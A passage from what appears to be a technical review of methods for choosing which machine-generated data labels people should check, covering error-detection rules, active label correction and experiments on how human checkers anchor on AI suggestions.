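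The choice of model made a large difference. Even with GPT-4o-mini's best prompts, the simulated reviewer had to check 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS to reach 90% accuracy. Prompts that told Gemma to be sceptical, or to assume the formula was wrong until it had failed to find a flaw, made its results worse. Reviewing the longest sentences or formulas first requires no model and worked better than random order, but far less well than using the models' verdicts. The two experts who made the gold labels initially disagreed about whether 9.1% of the FOLIO formulas and 7% of those in MALLS were correct, so a real reviewer would do worse than the simulated one.

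Applying verdicts automatically can also make labels worse. In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash label 1,881 messages from online maths tutors, then keep or revise either their own labels or another model's. When the models checked their own labels, chance-adjusted agreement with the gold labels nearly doubled. When they checked another model's labels, it rose by 37% on average, but it fell for some pairs of models on some kinds of message.

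The gold labels make these results hard to interpret. One researcher and Gemini each labelled all the messages, and a second researcher decided only the 501 cases in which they differed. The second researcher did not know which label came from the model and chose Gemini's 53% of the time. Gemini's labels from that process therefore match about 88% of the gold labels, which favours Gemini, one of the three models under test. Any mistake that Gemini shared with the first researcher also became a gold label.

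### Looking for labels that do not fit

An older family of rules trains a classifier on the dataset's own labels and looks for those that don't fit. It includes confident learning, which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied to ten well-known datasets. The method works in steps:

1. A model trains on part of the data and predicts the rest, in rotation, so that it never scores a label it has trained on.
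2. For each class, the method calculates the average probability of that class among the items with its label. This serves as a threshold. A photograph labelled "cat" that exceeds the threshold for "dog" is a likely error.
3. From the counts of such cases, the method estimates how many labels are wrong in total.
4. It flags that many items, starting with those where the probability of the given label falls furthest below that of the best alternative.

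The separate thresholds account for a model being more confident about some classes than others. Five crowd workers looked at each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they looked at a sample. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. This share ranged from 15% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with very few errors, to 90% on AudioSet, a collection of sound recordings.

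Another rule follows the model during training. A model usually learns correct labels early and memorises wrong ones later, so its early predictions can reveal an error. The area under the margin measures this:

suspicion = average over training passes of [highest probability of any other label − probability of the given label]

Suppose a photograph of a dog has the label "cat". After the first pass, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.2, a difference of 0.5. After the last pass, it has memorised the label and gives "dog" 0.3 and "cat" 0.6, a difference of −0.3. The two differences average 0.1. A correctly labelled photograph of a cat might have differences of −0.6 and −0.9, which average −0.75. The dog photograph ranks as more suspicious, although the final model gives "cat" the higher probability for both.

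### Updating the ranking as people answer

All these rules rank the labels once. *ActiveAED* (Weber and Plank, 2023) instead updates the ranking as an annotator corrects labels. The method trains ten models on different parts of the data, then scores each item by combining its area under the margin from models that trained on it and models that did not. The annotator checks the 50 most suspicious items and corrects any wrong labels. The method then retrains the models on the corrected data and repeats the cycle up to 40 times. Each correction removes a misleading example, which should help the next models recognise similar errors.

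The test used eight text datasets and a simulated annotator. The table shows average precision, with the best of the existing rules tested in the third column and the paper's own combination of ten models, without any updates, in the fourth.

| Dataset | Share of items with an error | Best existing rule | Ten models, no updates | ActiveAED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 4.8% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
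| SI-Flights | 44.8% | 80.9% | 80.3% | 86.6% |
| IMDb | 2.9% | 31.6% | 36.0% | 36.6% |
| SST | 5.0% | 47.1% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
| GUM | 49.4% | 99.5% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| CoNLL-2003 | 4.1% | 30.2% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| SI-Companies | 90.8% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| SI-Forex | 27.5% | 84.2% | 85.5% | 89.7% |

ActiveAED beat the existing rules on seven of the eight datasets, by up to six percentage points. Only part of the gain came from the human answers. On IMDb and SST, nearly all of it came from combining ten models, and the updates based on those answers added 0.6 points or less. On CoNLL-2003 and the three SI datasets, the updates added 1.4 to 6.3 points. They added the most on SI-Flights, one of the two datasets that the researchers used to develop the method.

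The improvement appears only after several batches, once the rule has found about 40% of the errors, so a project with time for a single batch gains nothing from updates. Batches also need to be small compared with the dataset. On SI-Flights, which has 500 items, batches of 100 worked about as well as batches of 50, but batches of 200 lost most of the benefit. Updates require ten new training runs after every batch, which was feasible here because the models were small.

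The low scores on IMDb and CoNLL-2003 may be partly due to errors left in the gold labels. People had corrected these datasets only where an earlier automatic filter, which for IMDb was confident learning, had flagged a possible error. If ActiveAED gave a high rank to a real error that the filter had missed, the test counted it as a wasted check.

### The errors that no rule flags

The best evidence about missed errors comes from ImageNet, where confident learning flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 test photographs, about 11%. Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine one flagged and one unflagged photograph from each of the 1,000 classes, where both existed. The experts found that 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones were wrong. The errors among the unflagged labels raised the estimated error rate of the whole set from about 6% to nearly 20%.

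These figures imply an error recall of only about 24%, because the flagged errors make up 0.11 × 41% = 4.5% of the photographs and the unflagged errors 0.89 × 16% = 14.2%. Checking every flagged label would therefore leave about three-quarters of the errors in place. Many of the unflagged errors were in photographs that showed two objects but had a label for only one. Recall was higher for plain mistakes, where the experts preferred the single alternative that the model suggested. These made up 17.7% of the flagged labels and 3.2% of the others, which implies an error recall of about 40%.

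Every selection rule has a blind spot of this kind. Checking a model's own confidence misses the mistakes it makes confidently, and comparing two models misses the mistakes they share. Language models that give verdicts can accept a plausible mistake, as GPT-4o-mini often did in Rajput and colleagues' experiment. A classifier trained on the dataset's own labels will not flag an error that occurs consistently, such as the label "dog" on every fox in a collection.

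When labels are boxes drawn around objects, an error may be a missing box, which leaves no label to rank. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, studied pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car. Several annotators searched 1,497 images for everyone visible. Under strict criteria for size and clarity, the original labels had missed or badly misplaced 330 pedestrians. One detector proposed boxes for 186 of these and another for 260, so 44% and 21% of the errors, respectively, would never have reached a checker. With no minimum size, detectors missed up to 66%. Better ranking would not recover these errors, because it covers only the boxes a detector has proposed.

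These tests can also miss errors that the language models share with the labels. Nahum and colleagues treated a label as correct whenever the models agreed with it, so their error rates of 6% to 21% are minimums, and their experiment could not measure error recall.

### Auditing the unchecked labels

A project can estimate how many wrong labels its selection rule misses by checking a random sample of the labels the rule did not select. If a share q of those labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So if a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate among the unselected labels is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For an error-free sample of size n, the limit is about 3/n.

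| Random checks without an error | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Yi audited the directories this way, checking one accepted field from each of the 60 columns, and found no errors. This rules out an error rate much above 5%, but there could still be several hundred wrong fields. Confirming the 0.4% error rate from the independence argument would take about 750 checks.

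In the running example, the rule leaves 8,000 labels unselected, 400 of which are wrong. A random sample of 300 of these labels would contain about 15 errors. The estimated error rate would then be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%, or roughly 250 to 650 wrong labels. If the selected labels contained 600 errors, the audit would also give an estimated error recall of 600/(600 + 400) = 60%, with an interval of about 48% to 71%.

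These calculations assume that the auditor makes no mistakes, which matters more here than in ordinary checks. Suppose the usual checker does the audit, catching 80% of wrong labels and rejecting 5% of right ones. That checker would reject 12 of the 15 wrong labels and about 14 of the 285 right ones, giving an apparent error rate of nearly 9% when the true rate is 5%. An audit therefore needs a more careful procedure than the main review. The experts who examined ImageNet spent an average of 67 seconds on each photograph, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers, and discussed every disagreement.

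An audit measures errors but removes few of them. The 300 checks in the example fix at most 15 of the 400 errors. They also show which kinds of mistake the rule misses, and a project can use these mistakes to train a verifier model or to decide whether to check a whole class. If the audit finds too many errors, the project can also check labels further down the ranked list, then draw a new sample from those still unchecked.

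### What each rule needs

| Selection rule | What the project needs | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | Probabilities or a stated confidence | Confident mistakes |
| Trained verifier model | Labels that people have already checked | Mistakes unlike those in its training data |
| Disagreement between models | At least two models run on every item | Mistakes that the models share |
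| Verdict from a language model | A model that can judge the task, run once more on every item | Plausible mistakes |
| Confident learning | A classifier trained on the labels, and its probabilities | Mistakes repeated throughout the dataset |
| ActiveAED | Repeated training and human answers in batches | The same, unless early corrections expose them |

The evidence does not show which rule is best. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, wrote that researchers rarely tested their methods on the same data, and ran 18 methods on nine English datasets. Weber and Plank compared their method with some of the strongest from that study, but both studies predate verdicts from today's language models. Among the newer rules, Wang and colleagues compared their verifier model with the labelling model's own score, and Brunello and colleagues compared verdicts with random order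 and order by length. Yi compared single models with one and two pairs but tested no other method.

None of these studies compares confidence, disagreement and verdicts as ways to rank the same machine labels. Scores from different studies can't show which works best, because the datasets differ in their share of errors and in how those errors arose. The scores also measure different things on different tasks, such as 51% precision on flagged human labels and 97% accuracy after a "yes" verdict.

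A project team can compare the rules itself. Suppose experts have labelled a random 500 items to set a threshold and found 50 errors in the machine's labels. Each rule can rank those 500 machine labels, and the best rule puts the most errors among the first 100. With 50 errors, an error recall of 60% has a margin of about 14 points either way, so the test is precise enough to reject a useless rule but not to choose between two good ones. Brunello and colleagues recommend a small test of this kind before anyone uses their method with a new model or dataset.

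## Tests with simulated annotators: choosing checks that improve the trained model

The selection rules compared so far all try to send wrong labels to a checker. When the labels are used only to train a model, checking other labels may be better, because some errors hardly affect what the model learns.

Suppose a machine has labelled 10,000 photographs from outdoor cameras. Of these, 5,000 show the same dog in a farmyard, and the machine has labelled 4,600 of them "dog" and 400 "cat". Another 40 show foxes, and the machine has labelled 20 of those "dog". Correcting the farmyard photographs would remove 400 errors, but a model trained on the uncorrected labels would probably recognise this dog anyway, because the right labels outnumber the wrong ones by more than eleven to one. Correcting the fox photographs would remove only 20 errors but double the number of correctly labelled foxes the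 model can learn from.

How much better fox recognition improves the score depends on how the project scores the model. Foxes make up 0.4% of the photographs, so on a test set with the same mix, recognizing every fox adds at most 0.4 percentage points to overall accuracy. If the score is instead the average of the accuracies for each of ten classes, raising the accuracy on foxes from 50% to 90% adds 4 points.

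Bernhardt and colleagues compared the two aims on 5,000 photographs, 30% of which had wrong labels. One rule put clear mistakes first. The other, an active-learning rule called BALD, picked photographs whose labels were expected to provide the most information about the model's parameters. With the same number of new labels, BALD removed far fewer errors than the error-seeking rule, but the retrained classifiers scored almost the same, 68.3% with BALD and 68.4% with the error-seeking rule. The score before any relabelling was 64.1%. On average, each error BALD removed therefore improved the classifier more. The error-seeking rule was still the better choice because it produced a similar score and a cleaner dataset.

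### CLARIFIER: three tiers of difficulty

Beck and colleagues call their three-tier method CLARIFIER. It starts from a small set of human labels and a large unlabelled pool, and each round has five steps:

1. An active-learning rule picks the hard items. The simplest such rule, entropy sampling, takes the items whose class probabilities are most evenly spread. The model's best guess becomes the suggested label.
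2. For each class, the method picks unlabelled items that resemble the labelled examples of that class, and suggests that class for all of them. These are the intermediate items.
3. The method accepts the model's labels on its most confident items without a check.
4. A person accepts or fixes the suggestions from steps 1 and 2.
5. All three groups join the training set, and the project retrains the model.

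If step 2 looked only for likeness to labelled cats, it would return near-copies of photographs that already have labels. CLARIFIER therefore measures the overlap between a chosen set A and the labelled examples Q:

overlap = f(A) + f(Q) − f(A and Q together)

Here f is the logarithm of the determinant of the items' similarity matrix, which is higher when the items differ more. If a candidate photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the only labelled cat, choosing it gives an overlap of 0.45. A second candidate, just as similar to the labelled cat, adds 0.31 if its similarity to the first candidate is 0.36, but only 0.01 if that similarity is 0.95. At each step, the method adds the item that raises the overlap most, so it collects varied photographs that all look like cats.

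A much simpler baseline, SUGGEST, keeps an ordinary active-learning rule and shows the annotator the model's guess for each item. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the annotation time needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of 1.15 to 1.4, assuming that fixing a label takes three times as long as accepting one, as in the group's timings. By the one-step formula, this saving corresponds to only about 20% to 43% of suggestions being right. Such low accuracy is plausible because active learning picks the items on which the model's guesses are worst.

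The group then compared CLARIFIER with SUGGEST on three datasets with many classes. For the same annotation effort, CLARIFIER's accuracy was up to 3 points higher on CIFAR-100 and up to 5 points higher on photographs of 200 bird species and 120 dog breeds. Compared with active learning without suggestions, CLARIFIER reduced annotation effort by a factor of between 1.0 (no saving) and 2.5.

The value of each tier depended on how much more it cost to fix a label than to accept one. When fixing cost only a little more, leaving out the hard items hurt the trained model most. When it cost much more, the hard items stopped mattering and the intermediate ones, whose suggested labels are more often right, became important. The unchecked labels brought a small gain at every cost ratio.

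These results come from three runs on CIFAR-100, two on the birds and one on the dogs. The researchers chose the size of each tier by hand and did not study how a new project should choose it. They also based the cost ratio on volunteers' work with other datasets. Someone who can't tell 200 bird species apart may need a field guide even to accept a correct suggestion, which would bring the two costs closer together. Beck and colleagues note that CLARIFIER helps little when the costs are close.

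### ACT: changing how much each label counts

*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents ACT, a method that chooses labels for human review by how likely they are to be wrong. GPT-4o labels every item, and a verifier model, by default also GPT-4o, estimates the probability that each label is wrong. To account for training, the project then decides how to convert these estimates into probabilities of human review and how much weight to give each label when training a model.

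Let π be the probability that a person reviews an item. For a reviewed item, the training loss is

loss = machine-label loss + (human-label loss − machine-label loss)/π

and for any other item it is the machine-label loss alone. This is the weighting that active statistical inference uses for estimates, and it makes the total loss equal, on average, to the loss on human labels.

Weighting each correction by 1/π, where π is the probability that a person reviews the label, worked badly for training when π was proportional to the estimated chance of an error. On photographs of 196 car models, with a budget for reviewing 9.6% of the labels, the trained classifier scored 11.5%, compared with 87.9% when all the labels came from humans. If π is 0.01 for a photograph and a person reviews it, its correction counts 100 times, so a few photographs can dominate training. Reviewing only the labels with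 the highest estimated chance of error, up to the budget, gave 86.0%, and a smoother version of this cut-off gave 86.2%.

With a strict cut-off, most items have no chance of a review, so the argument that the loss is right on average no longer applies. The loss is then an ordinary one in which human labels count fully and unreviewed machine labels may count for less, with a weight that the researchers chose between 0.6 and 1. The case for using this loss therefore rests on experiments. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on each kind of label, using the better of the two cut-offs for ACT.

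| Task | Labels reviewed | All human labels | Machine labels only | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 88.7% | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| Types of clothing | 21.8% | 93.0% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Car models | 9.6% | 87.9% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Emotion in tweets | 18.0% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| Irony in tweets | 33.8% | 70.2% | 60.7% | 68.5% |
| Questions about radiology images | 30.2% | 67.8% | 61.0% | 67.7% |

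ACT reduced the number of human labels needed by 66% to 90% and left a gap of 0.1 to 3.3 points. Each review budget equalled GPT-4o's error rate on the task, so every error would have been corrected if the verifier model had been perfect, but it missed many. On the radiology questions, reviews covered 160 of about 283 wrong labels, an error recall of 56%, and 13% of the labels were still wrong afterwards.

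The model trained on those radiology labels nevertheless came within 0.1 points of the one trained on human labels. Training on the same labels with the ordinary loss gave only 61.8%, so most of the improvement came from giving the unreviewed labels less weight. The test set has only 262 questions, each worth 0.4 points, and results varied by more than a point between runs, so the 0.1-point gap is imprecise. The weighted loss also had an extra setting to tune.

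Verifiers that were better at finding errors did not always lead to better classifiers. When Lin and colleagues tried six verifier models on the car photographs, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best at finding errors and also led to the best classifier. But InternVL2.5 found errors more efficiently than Qwen2.5-VL and led to a classifier that scored 0.35 points lower, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. Reviewing another 10% of the dataset helped more reliably, and nearly closed the gap to human labels on four of the six tasks.

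### One answer for many pixels

In semantic segmentation, every pixel of an image gets a class, such as "road" or "bicycle". Nobody can check millions of pixels one by one, so a correction method has to change many pixels with each answer.

In *Active Label Correction for Semantic Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a model divides each image into regions and labels them. The annotator sees one marked pixel and a question such as "Is this pixel a boat?", and names a class only if the machine label is wrong. The program copies the answer to the whole region. In a test with 20 people and 20 classes, where half of the machine labels were right, this question took 4.8 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds for naming the class outright. Answers were 95% accurate with both methods.

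Researchers usually score segmentation by mean intersection over union. For each class, they divide the number of pixels assigned to it in both the labels and the truth by the number assigned to it in either, then average over the classes. A rare class counts as much as a common one, so correcting the fox labels in the earlier example can noticeably raise the score.

Kim and colleagues compared four rules for choosing 5,000 pixels to ask about in PASCAL, a collection of everyday photographs. Their own rule adds up the model's uncertainty over a whole region, so it favours large regions. They attribute its comparatively low precision to this preference, but its corrections covered far more of the wrong pixels. They accept the extra questions about correct labels because confirming a correct label takes little effort. The resulting labels scored 83.0, compared with 56.6 to 60.0 for the other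 rules, and a model trained on them scored 68.7, compared with 56.8 to 59.0. Checking a large region that may well be right can therefore help more than fixing a small one that is certainly wrong.

### A2LC: extending an answer to similar regions

Street photographs contain many traffic lights, and a model that labels one of them "traffic sign" probably mislabels others too. With Kim and colleagues' method, people may have to correct each one separately. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A2LC*, add an automatic step that learns from the answers:

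1. A segmentation model scores every region by its doubt about the label, with extra weight for rare classes.
2. A simulated annotator gives the true class of the highest-scoring regions.
3. A small network learns from these answers to predict a region's class from the features that the segmentation model has computed for it.
4. The network predicts a class for every region outside the current batch of questions. Its prediction replaces the old label only if its confidence is at least 0.99, the new class is not in the rarer half of the classes, and the old label is not the rarest class.
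5. The segmentation model trains on the updated labels, and the next round begins.

Each class's weight is the ratio of the rarest class's pixel count to its own, raised to a power that grows with the dataset's imbalance. For a class 20 times as common as the rarest, the weight is 0.05 if the power is 1, but 0.69 if the power is 0.125. Rare classes therefore get much more weight than common ones only when the dataset is very imbalanced.

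The experiments ran for five rounds. Each round had 10,000 answers for Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and 1,000 for PASCAL. The table shows the final scores.

| Dataset | Initial labels | Labels, Kim's method | Labels, A2LC | Model, Kim's method | Model, A2LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 50.7 | 67.0 | 85.3 | 58.6 | 70.5 |
| PASCAL | 58.6 | 77.1 | 88.1 | 65.5 | 68.4 |

On Cityscapes, the model trained after one round of A2LC was better than the one trained after five rounds of the older method, so A2LC needed a fifth of the answers. On PASCAL, A2LC was slightly worse for two rounds and moved ahead after the third. The 27% gain that Jeon and colleagues report for Cityscapes is the relative improvement in the labels. The trained model improved by 20%, or 12 points. On PASCAL, labels that scored 11 points higher improved the model by only 3 points.

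The automatic step accounts for only part of this. On Cityscapes, adding either that step or the rare-class weighting to the older method raised the model's score from 58.6 to about 67 or 68, and adding both raised it to 70.1. On PASCAL, where the classes are more balanced, the weighting made no difference to the labels.

### When an extended correction spreads an error

Jeon and colleagues also counted how many of the automatic changes were right.

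| Dataset | Regions changed | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 22,105 | 4,229 (19%) | 13,481 (61%) |
| PASCAL | 1,629 | 79 (5%) | 1,340 (82%) |

The step helped on both datasets because it corrected many more labels than it made wrong. But 39% of the changed regions on Cityscapes had a wrong label afterwards, despite the required confidence of 0.99. If every change gave a region a different label, then all 4,229 changed labels that had been right became wrong.

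Extending corrections does harm when most of the labels it changes were already right. This becomes more likely in later rounds, as the dataset improves. Jeon and colleagues raise the confidence threshold over time to change labels more cautiously. A project without gold labels could have a person compare the old and new labels for a random 100 of the proposed changes, then apply the changes only if the new labels are right more often.

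An extension can go wrong if a region covers parts of two objects, because a correct answer about one pixel is then wrong for others. Kim and colleagues found a few such failures, and A2LC reduces the risk by asking about whole regions. Two classes may also look so alike that the network learns the wrong boundary between them. Rare classes are especially risky because the network trains on few examples of them, which is why step 4 places two restrictions on them.

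Human error is another possible cause, but the A2LC experiments could not show its effect because their simulated annotator never made mistakes. If a checker gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong and a program copies each answer to four similar regions, the 50 mistakes become 250. A2LC's network learns from all the answers together, so a few scattered mistakes may have little effect on it. But if the checker always labels a certain kind of sign as a traffic light, the network will learn to do the same. As in self-training, the selection rule then becomes less likely to pick those regions for checking again.

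### Dividing a budget between new labels and old ones

The methods above assume that people either label new items or check existing labels, but a growing project needs the same people to do both. In *Deep Active Learning with Noisy Oracle in Object Detection*, Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues tested how to divide the work between these tasks when the labels are boxes around objects.

Their simulated labeller made mistakes on 20% of the boxes, leaving out half of these and giving the other half the wrong class. After each batch of new labels, a simulated reviewer checked suspected errors and made the wrong decision 5% of the time. The selection rule picked confident detections where there was no label as possible missing boxes, and labels to which the detector gave a low probability as possible wrong classes. A review used as much of the labelling budget as a new box.

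On images of scattered handwritten letters, spending 10% to 20% of the budget on reviews gave better detectors than spending all of it on new labels. At 30% the two plans were about equal, and at 40% the detectors were worse than with new labels alone. A rough calculation suggests that at 40%, many reviews go to boxes that are already correct. With 200 units per round and 20% for reviews, the labeller adds 160 boxes with about 32 errors. If three-quarters of the 40 reviews land on a real error, the reviewer fixes about 28, almost as many as the labeller adds. With 40% for reviews, there are 80 reviews for only 24 new errors. The best share therefore depends on the labeller's error rate, as Schubert and colleagues also suspect.

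The table shows the detectors' mean average precision on the letters after 4,000 units. In the runs that included reviews, a fifth of the budget went to them.

| Detector | New labels only, random images | With reviews, random images | With reviews, uncertain images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| RetinaNet | 78.0 | 80.4 | 81.9 |

The largest gain from reviews alone was about 4.5 points, for RetinaNet after 2,000 units. Reviews also helped on real street scenes. But reviewing random labels was worse than reviewing none, because only about one in five had an error. With the selection rule, over 90% of the suspected missing boxes and more than half of the suspected wrong classes on the letters were real errors.

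Counting a review as the same amount of work as drawing a box probably overstates the work of reviewing, since people check a box much faster than they draw one. But they still have to draw any box they confirm is missing, which removes part of that advantage.

Goh and Mueller score labelled and unlabelled items on the same scale and collect the next label for whichever item scores lowest, instead of using a fixed share. For a labelled item, the score is a weighted average of three numbers: the model's probability for the current label, the estimated reliability of the person who gave it, and 1/K, where K is the number of classes. An unlabelled item has no annotator, so its score averages only the model's highest probability and 1/K.

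With ten classes, equal weights and an annotator who is right 90% of the time, an unlabelled photograph that the model calls "dog" with a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45. A similar photograph that a person has already labelled "dog" scores (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60. The lower score has priority, so the unlabelled photograph goes to an annotator first. If the person instead wrote "cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.1, the labelled photograph scores (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.37 and is labelled again before the unlabelled one goes to an annotator. An overconfident model would distort these comparisons, so Goh and Mueller recalibrate its probabilities in every round.

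Bernhardt and colleagues' active label cleaning spends the whole budget on old labels and leaves new items to future work. Its ranking has two parts:

priority = −log(probability of the given label) − entropy of the model's probabilities

The entropy is high when the model is undecided, which lowers the item's priority. For a photograph labelled "cat", the priority is 2.80 if the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 and "cat" 0.05, 0.24 if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and −0.15 if they are 0.05 and 0.95. Each chosen item receives new labels until one class has a majority, so leaving undecided cases until later reduces the number of answers needed. In simulations, random selection needed 2.5 times as many answers as the simplest version of the method to get 90% of the labels right on photographs, and three times as many on chest X-rays.

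Cleaning helped most when the training method was sensitive to errors. The best ranking raised an ordinary classifier's score from 64.1% to 70.9%. A classifier that had first learned from the images without labels rose only from 78.7% to 80.3%, because wrong labels had lowered its score by just two points.

Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test set to an acceptable level before relabelling any of the training set. In one of their tests, faulty labels had ranked the worse of two classifiers first. Relabelling a tenth of the test set made the two nearly level, and relabelling a fifth put the better one ahead by 0.6 points. That was enough to pick the right model, though its true lead was about 4 points.

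### What a simulated annotator leaves out

These experiments measure human effort by the answer instead of by time. Lin and colleagues charge 8 cents for each human label, whether it is a new label or a review. Jeon and colleagues count each region as one answer, although a stretch of road takes less thought than a blurred sign. A method that asks few questions can therefore look efficient even if those questions take longer to answer.

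A simulated annotator is also as accurate on the last item as on the first. When Kim and colleagues corrected PASCAL, two people each spent about 60 hours on 81,000 regions, or 2.7 seconds per region if both covered all of them. The 20 people in the short test took 4.8 seconds per question. The faster pace may reflect practice, easier regions or less care.

A stored answer does not depend on the label shown, but a real person's answer may. CLARIFIER's intermediate items are especially hard for people because the method chooses them for their resemblance to the suggested class. A person who sees a malamute with the suggestion "husky" may well accept it, and the wrong label then enters the training set as a human label with full weight. Schubert and colleagues' simulated reviewer makes mistakes equally often on right and wrong labels, and no more often when the suggestion is plausible.

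Most of the simulations also assume that each item has a single right label, though people often disagree about whether a tweet is ironic. Bernhardt and colleagues' photographs had about 51 human labels each, so their simulation could reproduce such disagreement, but it still treated the majority label as correct.

These omissions favour rules that pick hard items, because real people are most likely to err on those. Suppose correcting a hard item improves the model 1.3 times as much as correcting a plain mistake. With a perfect annotator, hard items are the better choice. But if real checkers catch 90% of plain mistakes and only 60% of hard ones, the average gain from showing them a wrong label, measured in corrected plain mistakes, is 0.9 for a plain mistake and 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 for a hard item, so plain mistakes are the better choice.

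## Experiments with annotators: which wrong labels people catch

Real people catch some kinds of labeling mistake far more often than others, whereas a simulated annotator either catches every wrong label or misses a fixed share of them, whatever the mistake. The largest experiment on this is in *Bias in the Loop* by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Beck group that timed volunteers on photographs.

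The researchers showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was correct. (Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 the rest of its supply chain.) The researchers wrote the values by hand, without AI, and based the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made on such tables. Experts had already labelled the tables, and their labels served as gold labels.

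The experiment varied three things at random, which made eight groups:

- Some workers who rejected a value also had to enter the right one. The others only had to reject it.
- The first three values were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of their values were wrong and three were right.

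| What was wrong with the value | Workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt number, for example with confused digits | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or scope in the same table | about 77% |
| A number that broke one of the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

A worker can catch the first two kinds of error just by comparing the value with the table. Catching the third kind requires understanding the rules, for example that a figure must cover the whole company. The rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, but more than two-thirds of the workers still accepted the wrong value. The scored part had only four wrong values, so each of these rates is probably based on one or two tables. The 31% therefore reflects how hard one rule was to apply, and other rules could be easier or harder.

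Lack of knowledge also led workers to reject right values. Only someone who knew two ways of accounting for electricity could tell that one of the values was right, and 79% of workers rejected it. If each of the four wrong tables had a different error, the overall accuracy of about 67% implies that workers rejected roughly one in ten of the other two right values. The checker in the running example, who catches 80% of wrong labels and rejects 5% of right ones, is therefore realistic only for errors that anyone can see.

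### Having to enter the right value

Workers who had to enter the right value rejected fewer values. They missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms, as one would expect if people avoid the answer that makes more work.

The paper describes the effect of this requirement on accuracy in three different ways. The abstract emphasizes that it reduced engagement and led workers to accept more wrong suggestions. In the descriptive results, workers who had to enter the value were slightly more accurate than those who did not (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028). The regression, which adjusts for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time, shows no change in accuracy. The requirement clearly exchanged one kind of mistake for the other, and any effect on the total number of mistakes was small.

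That balance depends on how many of the values are wrong. If s is the share of wrong labels among those checked, then

change in errors = s × (rise in missed errors) − (1 − s) × (fall in false alarms)

If the requirement raised missed errors by 4 percentage points and lowered false alarms by 6, the overall error rate would fall by only 0.3 points in the experiment, where the share of wrong labels, s, was 4/7. It would fall by 3 points in a batch where 30% of the labels are wrong. So a requirement that makes people miss more errors could still leave a mostly correct dataset cleaner. The abstract's concern is more relevant to self-training, where a kind of mistake that checkers regularly accept does more harm than the same number of scattered mistakes.

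### First impressions, money and attitudes

Neither the bonus nor whether the first three values were right affected how workers did on the next seven. Beck, Eckman and colleagues suggest that workers may already have been trying as hard as they could, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach.

Workers who thought well of AI and automation missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics, though sceptics rejected more correct values. According to the abstract, attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance. The researchers measured attitudes in a survey a week earlier rather than assigning them, so sceptics may have differed in other ways that made them better checkers. The roughly 56% of the sample who never took the survey performed much like the workers who favoured AI, which is a reason not to assume that ordinary crowd workers will be sceptical.

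Hurrying does not seem to explain the missed errors. Workers spent about as long on wrong values (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). Time on the whole task had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower workers did better in the regression, which sorted workers into four groups by time.

Every worker saw a suggested value, so there was no comparison group to show how much the suggestions influenced the answers.

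### Anchoring on a shown label

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured it in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using a task with no single right answer. Their 410 crowd workers read quotes from community conversations and marked the themes in each. (The conference version's abstract gives the number as 350.) The main set had 200 quotes from New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic, with 20 possible themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism".

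One group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels, one as a list under the quote, one as the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one as highlighted answers in the form. In each group, five people labelled each quote, and a theme usually counted if at least three of them chose it. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels people also chose.

| People who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
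|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting the answers in the form produced the 38% in the last row, so the screen layout mattered as well as the suggestion. Text suggestions from Llama 3.1 had a weaker but still strong influence, and a majority chose 65% of the model's labels.

The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude. Without them, "basing decisions on data" was one of the rarest themes, with 4 occurrences. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels as a list, it occurred 19 times and tied for second place among people's inner motivations for a health decision.

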